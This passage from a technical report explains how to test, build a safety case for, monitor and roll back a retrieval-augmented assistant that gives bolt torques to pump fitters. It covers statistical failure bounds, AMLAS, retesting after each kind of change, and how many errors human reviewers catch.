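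For that decision, the questions should come from people who know the work. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (Zhou, 2026) proposes "golden sets", in which experts pair typical questions with the facts an answer must contain. It also recommends a shadow deployment, in which the system answers real questions but nobody acts on the answers. The pump company could run its assistant this way for a few months while technicians kept using the printed manuals. The company would then have real questions for testing, including ones no engineer would have thought of.

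### What a run without failures can prove

Suppose the company asks 300 independent questions and every answer is right. As with a random sample of passages, the chance of a clean run at a true failure rate of p is (1 − p)^300. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives an upper bound on p:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The company can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. With a higher rate, at least one failure would have turned up in more than 95 out of 100 such tests. For n tests without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n once n is fairly large:

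| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

A single wrong answer raises the number of tests needed for the 1 percent bound from about 300 to 473. If the company repairs the fault, it can't keep the other 299 results, because the repair may have broken something else.

The bound applies only to the tested snapshot and settings, and to questions like those in the test. Thirty questions in ten wordings each are not 300 independent tests, since all ten wordings of a question may depend on the same passage. In the worst case, the table's row for 30 applies. If only 10 of the 300 questions deal with releasing pressure, the bound for that subject is 26 percent.

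The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that any estimate of how well a system detects unfamiliar inputs assumes that the test examples represent those it will meet later, an assumption nobody can check before deployment. The report also finds that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards, partly because they rely on statistical assumptions that discount rare events.

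A 1 percent failure rate is far too high for a severe hazard. If technicians asked 10,000 torque questions a year, a rate just under 1 percent would mean almost 100 wrong torque values. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. Somebody would have to know the right answer to each question, and the nightly update would probably replace the snapshot before the tests had finished.

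Values such as bolt torques are better checked in full than by sampling. If software compares every torque in an answer with an approved record and blocks any mismatch, an engineer can test that software on every value in the record, which takes seconds for six hundred torques. Sampling is then needed only for failures that the comparison can't catch, such as looking up the wrong bolt.

### AMLAS as a starting point for a safety case

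A safety case explains why the test results and other evidence are good enough for a particular use. Lee and colleagues describe three parts. A claim is a statement that is true or false, evidence consists of test results and other established facts, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York, provides a method for building such a case. Its six stages cover the scope, the safety requirements, the data, and the model's training, verification and deployment.

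The data stage covers only the data used to create a model, test it during development and verify it independently, so it doesn't cover revision D. The method also focuses on models that developers train on labelled examples before use. A pump company that rents a language model from a vendor can't examine the training data, so it couldn't complete the data stage for the model either.

The first and last stages are more useful for RAG. The first derives the requirements for the machine-learning component from the hazards of the whole system. The last requires tests in realistic scenarios and a log of expected erroneous inputs and outputs. A superseded passage is one such input. Developers must repeat the last stage whenever they deploy an update. Hawkins and colleagues also insist on hiding the verification data from the developers. For the same reason, an engineer who has used a set of questions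 to choose k shouldn't reuse them as evidence that the assistant is safe.

The company would need to add its own stage for retrieved documents. It would set requirements for properties of the documents, such as timeliness and traceability, and show that each snapshot meets them. It would also show that the search returns each value with its conditions, and that the model reports both. It would need to renew all this evidence as the collection changed.

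### A safety case for the pump assistant

The claim might be that the assistant is acceptably safe for giving tightening torques to qualified fitters. The context of use would limit the claim to listed pumps, one approved snapshot and one set of settings. It would also specify that the fitter enters the pump's serial number and can open the original page. The claim would not cover apprentices, emergencies or other equipment.

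The argument is that a wrong or incomplete torque instruction can lead to harm only if at least one of the following statements is false:

| Statement | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The collection has the right torque for every listed pump | Two people compared each value with the manual | The manual itself may be wrong, or the manufacturer may have announced a change elsewhere |
| The search returns each torque with its conditions and warnings | Searches for every bolt, in several wordings | Fitters may use wordings that nobody tried |
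| The answer gives the value, unit and conditions correctly | End-to-end tests, and software that compares each torque with the approved record | The software may look up the wrong bolt |
| The assistant declines when it lacks the answer | Questions about similar pumps that are not in the collection | A closely related passage may still mislead the model |
| Fitters notice the errors that remain | A trial with planted errors | Fitters may become less careful after a year of right answers |
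| The other statements remain true after changes | Change records and repeated tests | The vendor may alter the model without notice |

Somebody with the authority to stop the project has to decide whether the remaining doubts are acceptable. If a failed bolt could kill someone, doubt about whether fitters will become less careful might be reason enough to show them only the manual page, without a generated answer. For a bolt on a cover plate, the same evidence could be enough to justify showing the generated answer.

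Published assurance cases for RAG systems seem to be rare, so the company would have few examples to follow. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026) uses RAG to write assurance cases for compliance with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, not to show that a RAG system is safe. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and applied their own templates to a government system that evaluates tenders.

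*TE of AI Enabled System Case Study* (Charnetzki, 2025) presents a hazard analysis of RAG systems using STPA, a method for finding unsafe interactions between the parts of a system, including its users. Its scenarios include poor output that nobody detects, output that the user can't correct, and users who rely on the system too much or too little. The company could use an analysis like this to identify the hazards for a safety case, but it would still have to collect the evidence.

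### Tests after each kind of change

Most safety standards and regulations already require version control, retesting and recertification when a safety-critical system changes, according to the National Academies. In a RAG system, different changes call for different tests:

| Change | Tests | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New document | Compare its critical values with the original. Repeat all earlier questions that now retrieve different passages, and add questions about the new document | New passages can displace correct ones, and the old questions don't cover new subjects |
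| Withdrawn document | Search for distinctive sentences from it, including in stored answers. Ask questions that only this document answered | A copy may survive, and the model should now use the replacement or decline |
| New embedding model | Rebuild the index, reset the similarity threshold, and repeat all search tests and then all end-to-end tests | Every score and ranking can change |
| New language model | Repeat all end-to-end tests several times, including unanswerable questions, harmful requests and planted commands | The model may read, refuse or convert units differently even when the passages are the same |
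| Changed instruction | Repeat the end-to-end tests, with extra attention to warnings, conditions and refusals | A few words in the instruction can affect every answer |

Testing in steps makes a fault easier to find. For a new embedding model, *RAGOps* (2025) recommends testing the embeddings on their own, then the retriever together with the stored documents (both depend on the embeddings), and finally the whole system.

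Zhou proposes repeating a fixed set of important questions after any change to the model, the prompt template or the ranking method, and after "major updates" to the documents. Even a small edit can be major, since changing one digit of a torque value could matter more than adding a thousand pages of sales brochures.

In *When Knowledge Changes*, Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026) tested whether answers change when they should. They altered documents, passages or retrieval settings to create more than 28,000 test cases, then compared each answer with the original one. If someone reformats an irrelevant document, the answer should stay the same. If a fact changes, the answer should change with it, and if the evidence disappears, the system should express uncertainty. The answers broke these rules in 4.9 to 10.2 percent of cases, depending on the question set.

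The pump company could use this method without preparing a list of right answers. An engineer could change 38 N·m to 39 in a trial copy of the collection and ask for the torque again. An answer of 38 would mean the number came from another passage or from the model's memory.

Kim and colleagues made some changes before indexing and others directly to the retrieved passages. Changing the retrieved passages avoids rebuilding the index, but it can't replace making changes before indexing because the two methods exposed largely different faults. Retrieving more passages, using a stronger model and reranking together fixed only 43.1 percent of the faults on which the researchers tried these remedies.

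### When a larger collection changes the answers

Adding documents can change answers even if nobody edits the existing ones. Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, expanded an index of web pages from one section of a large collection to seven. They kept the same model, instruction and number of retrieved documents, and asked 400 factual questions twice with each index. Since a model can give different answers to the same prompt, they subtracted this ordinary variation from the total. In percentage points:

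disagreement between the two indexes − disagreement within the same index = 21.125 − 10.875 = 10.25

For 40 of the 400 questions, the system gave one answer both times with the small index and a different answer both times with the large one. When asked to name Darth Vader's Star Destroyer, it gave the reference answer, the Devastator, with the small index and another ship, the Executor, with the large one. Some changes were improvements. The system couldn't say who plays Jill Bigelow in *Line of Duty* with the small index, but correctly named Polly Walker with the large one.

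Despite this, accuracy barely changed. Of 800 pairs of answers, 46 went from matching the reference to not matching it and 34 went the other way, a net loss of 12 matches, or 1.5 percentage points. In another 155 pairs, the two answers differed but neither matched the reference.

The expansion was much more drastic than a typical nightly update, since on average only 1.19 of the eight retrieved documents stayed the same. The effect was also smaller on a second set of 200 questions, at about 2.1 percentage points after subtracting ordinary variation. But the pump company could apply the same method to an update of any size.

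### Monitoring, reproducing errors and rolling back

Tests before release can't include every question that technicians will ask, so the company also has to monitor the assistant in use. Zhou suggests tracking refusal rates, user feedback and the kinds of questions people ask, and repeating selected tests on the live system. A sudden rise in refusals about one pump might mean that its manual has dropped out of the index. A fall can also be a bad sign, because the assistant may have started guessing instead of refusing.

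The Safety-Critical Systems Club also requires operators to monitor changes in how a system is used and assess how they affect its assurance. If apprentices start using an assistant that the company approved for qualified fitters, the safety case does not cover them, even though the software is the same.

To investigate a wrong answer, an engineer needs a record of the question, the snapshot, the retrieved passages in order, the settings, the instruction, the model version and the full answer. An agentic system should also log every search the model made. Suppose a fitter reports that the assistant gave 45 N·m for the new bolt. The engineer might find in the log that the passage came from revision C but was labelled "revision D", and could then correct the label.

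If the passages were right, the engineer can send the same prompt to the same model again. One correct answer isn't conclusive, since a rare error may not recur for many runs. The vendor may also have withdrawn the old model, making it impossible to repeat the original conditions. Lee and colleagues point out that changes like this, outside the owner's control, undermine the idea of approving a system once and then freezing it.

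Rolling back means returning to the last approved combination of snapshot, settings and models. The index and the embedding model have to be rolled back together, because similarity scores are meaningless if the query and the index were embedded with different models. An old snapshot may contain documents that have since been withdrawn, so the company needs a separate list of withdrawn documents that the software applies to every snapshot. Rolling back doesn't correct work already done, such as a bolt tightened to the wrong value, so the log has to record which fitters received that value.

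### How much a human reviewer can catch

The last safeguard is usually the person reading the answer. The National Academies describes medical imaging tools that advise a practitioner, who remains responsible for the patient. It says this arrangement conflicts with many approaches to safety-critical systems, which require evidence before deployment that the system is safe without human intervention.

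Hawkins and colleagues count human oversight as part of the system, but they warn about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Neither work reports how often people catch errors, and published measurements for RAG answers seem to be scarce. Individual cases show that trained people miss errors, but not how often. Lawyers are responsible for the briefs they file, yet a US appeals court found errors in one prepared with CoCounsel. Before the Qantas tail strike in Sydney, a procedure intended to catch data entry errors missed two.

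Even a fairly good reviewer misses many errors. If fitters caught 80 percent of the 485 wrong answers in the earlier example, 97 would remain. These would tend to be plausible, because a fitter would probably question a torque of 380 N·m but not one of 45 N·m.

The company could measure this in a workshop trial by planting wrong answers and counting how many the fitters notice. If they noticed 18 out of 20, the 95 percent upper bound on the share they miss would still be about 28 percent. They would probably also be more alert in a trial than on a night shift.

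Reviewers need something to compare the answer with. The assistant could display the original page first and ask the fitter to type in the torque, then reveal its own value only if the two disagree. Reading the table would take up some of the time the assistant was supposed to save, but that is probably worthwhile for a bolt that holds back pressure.
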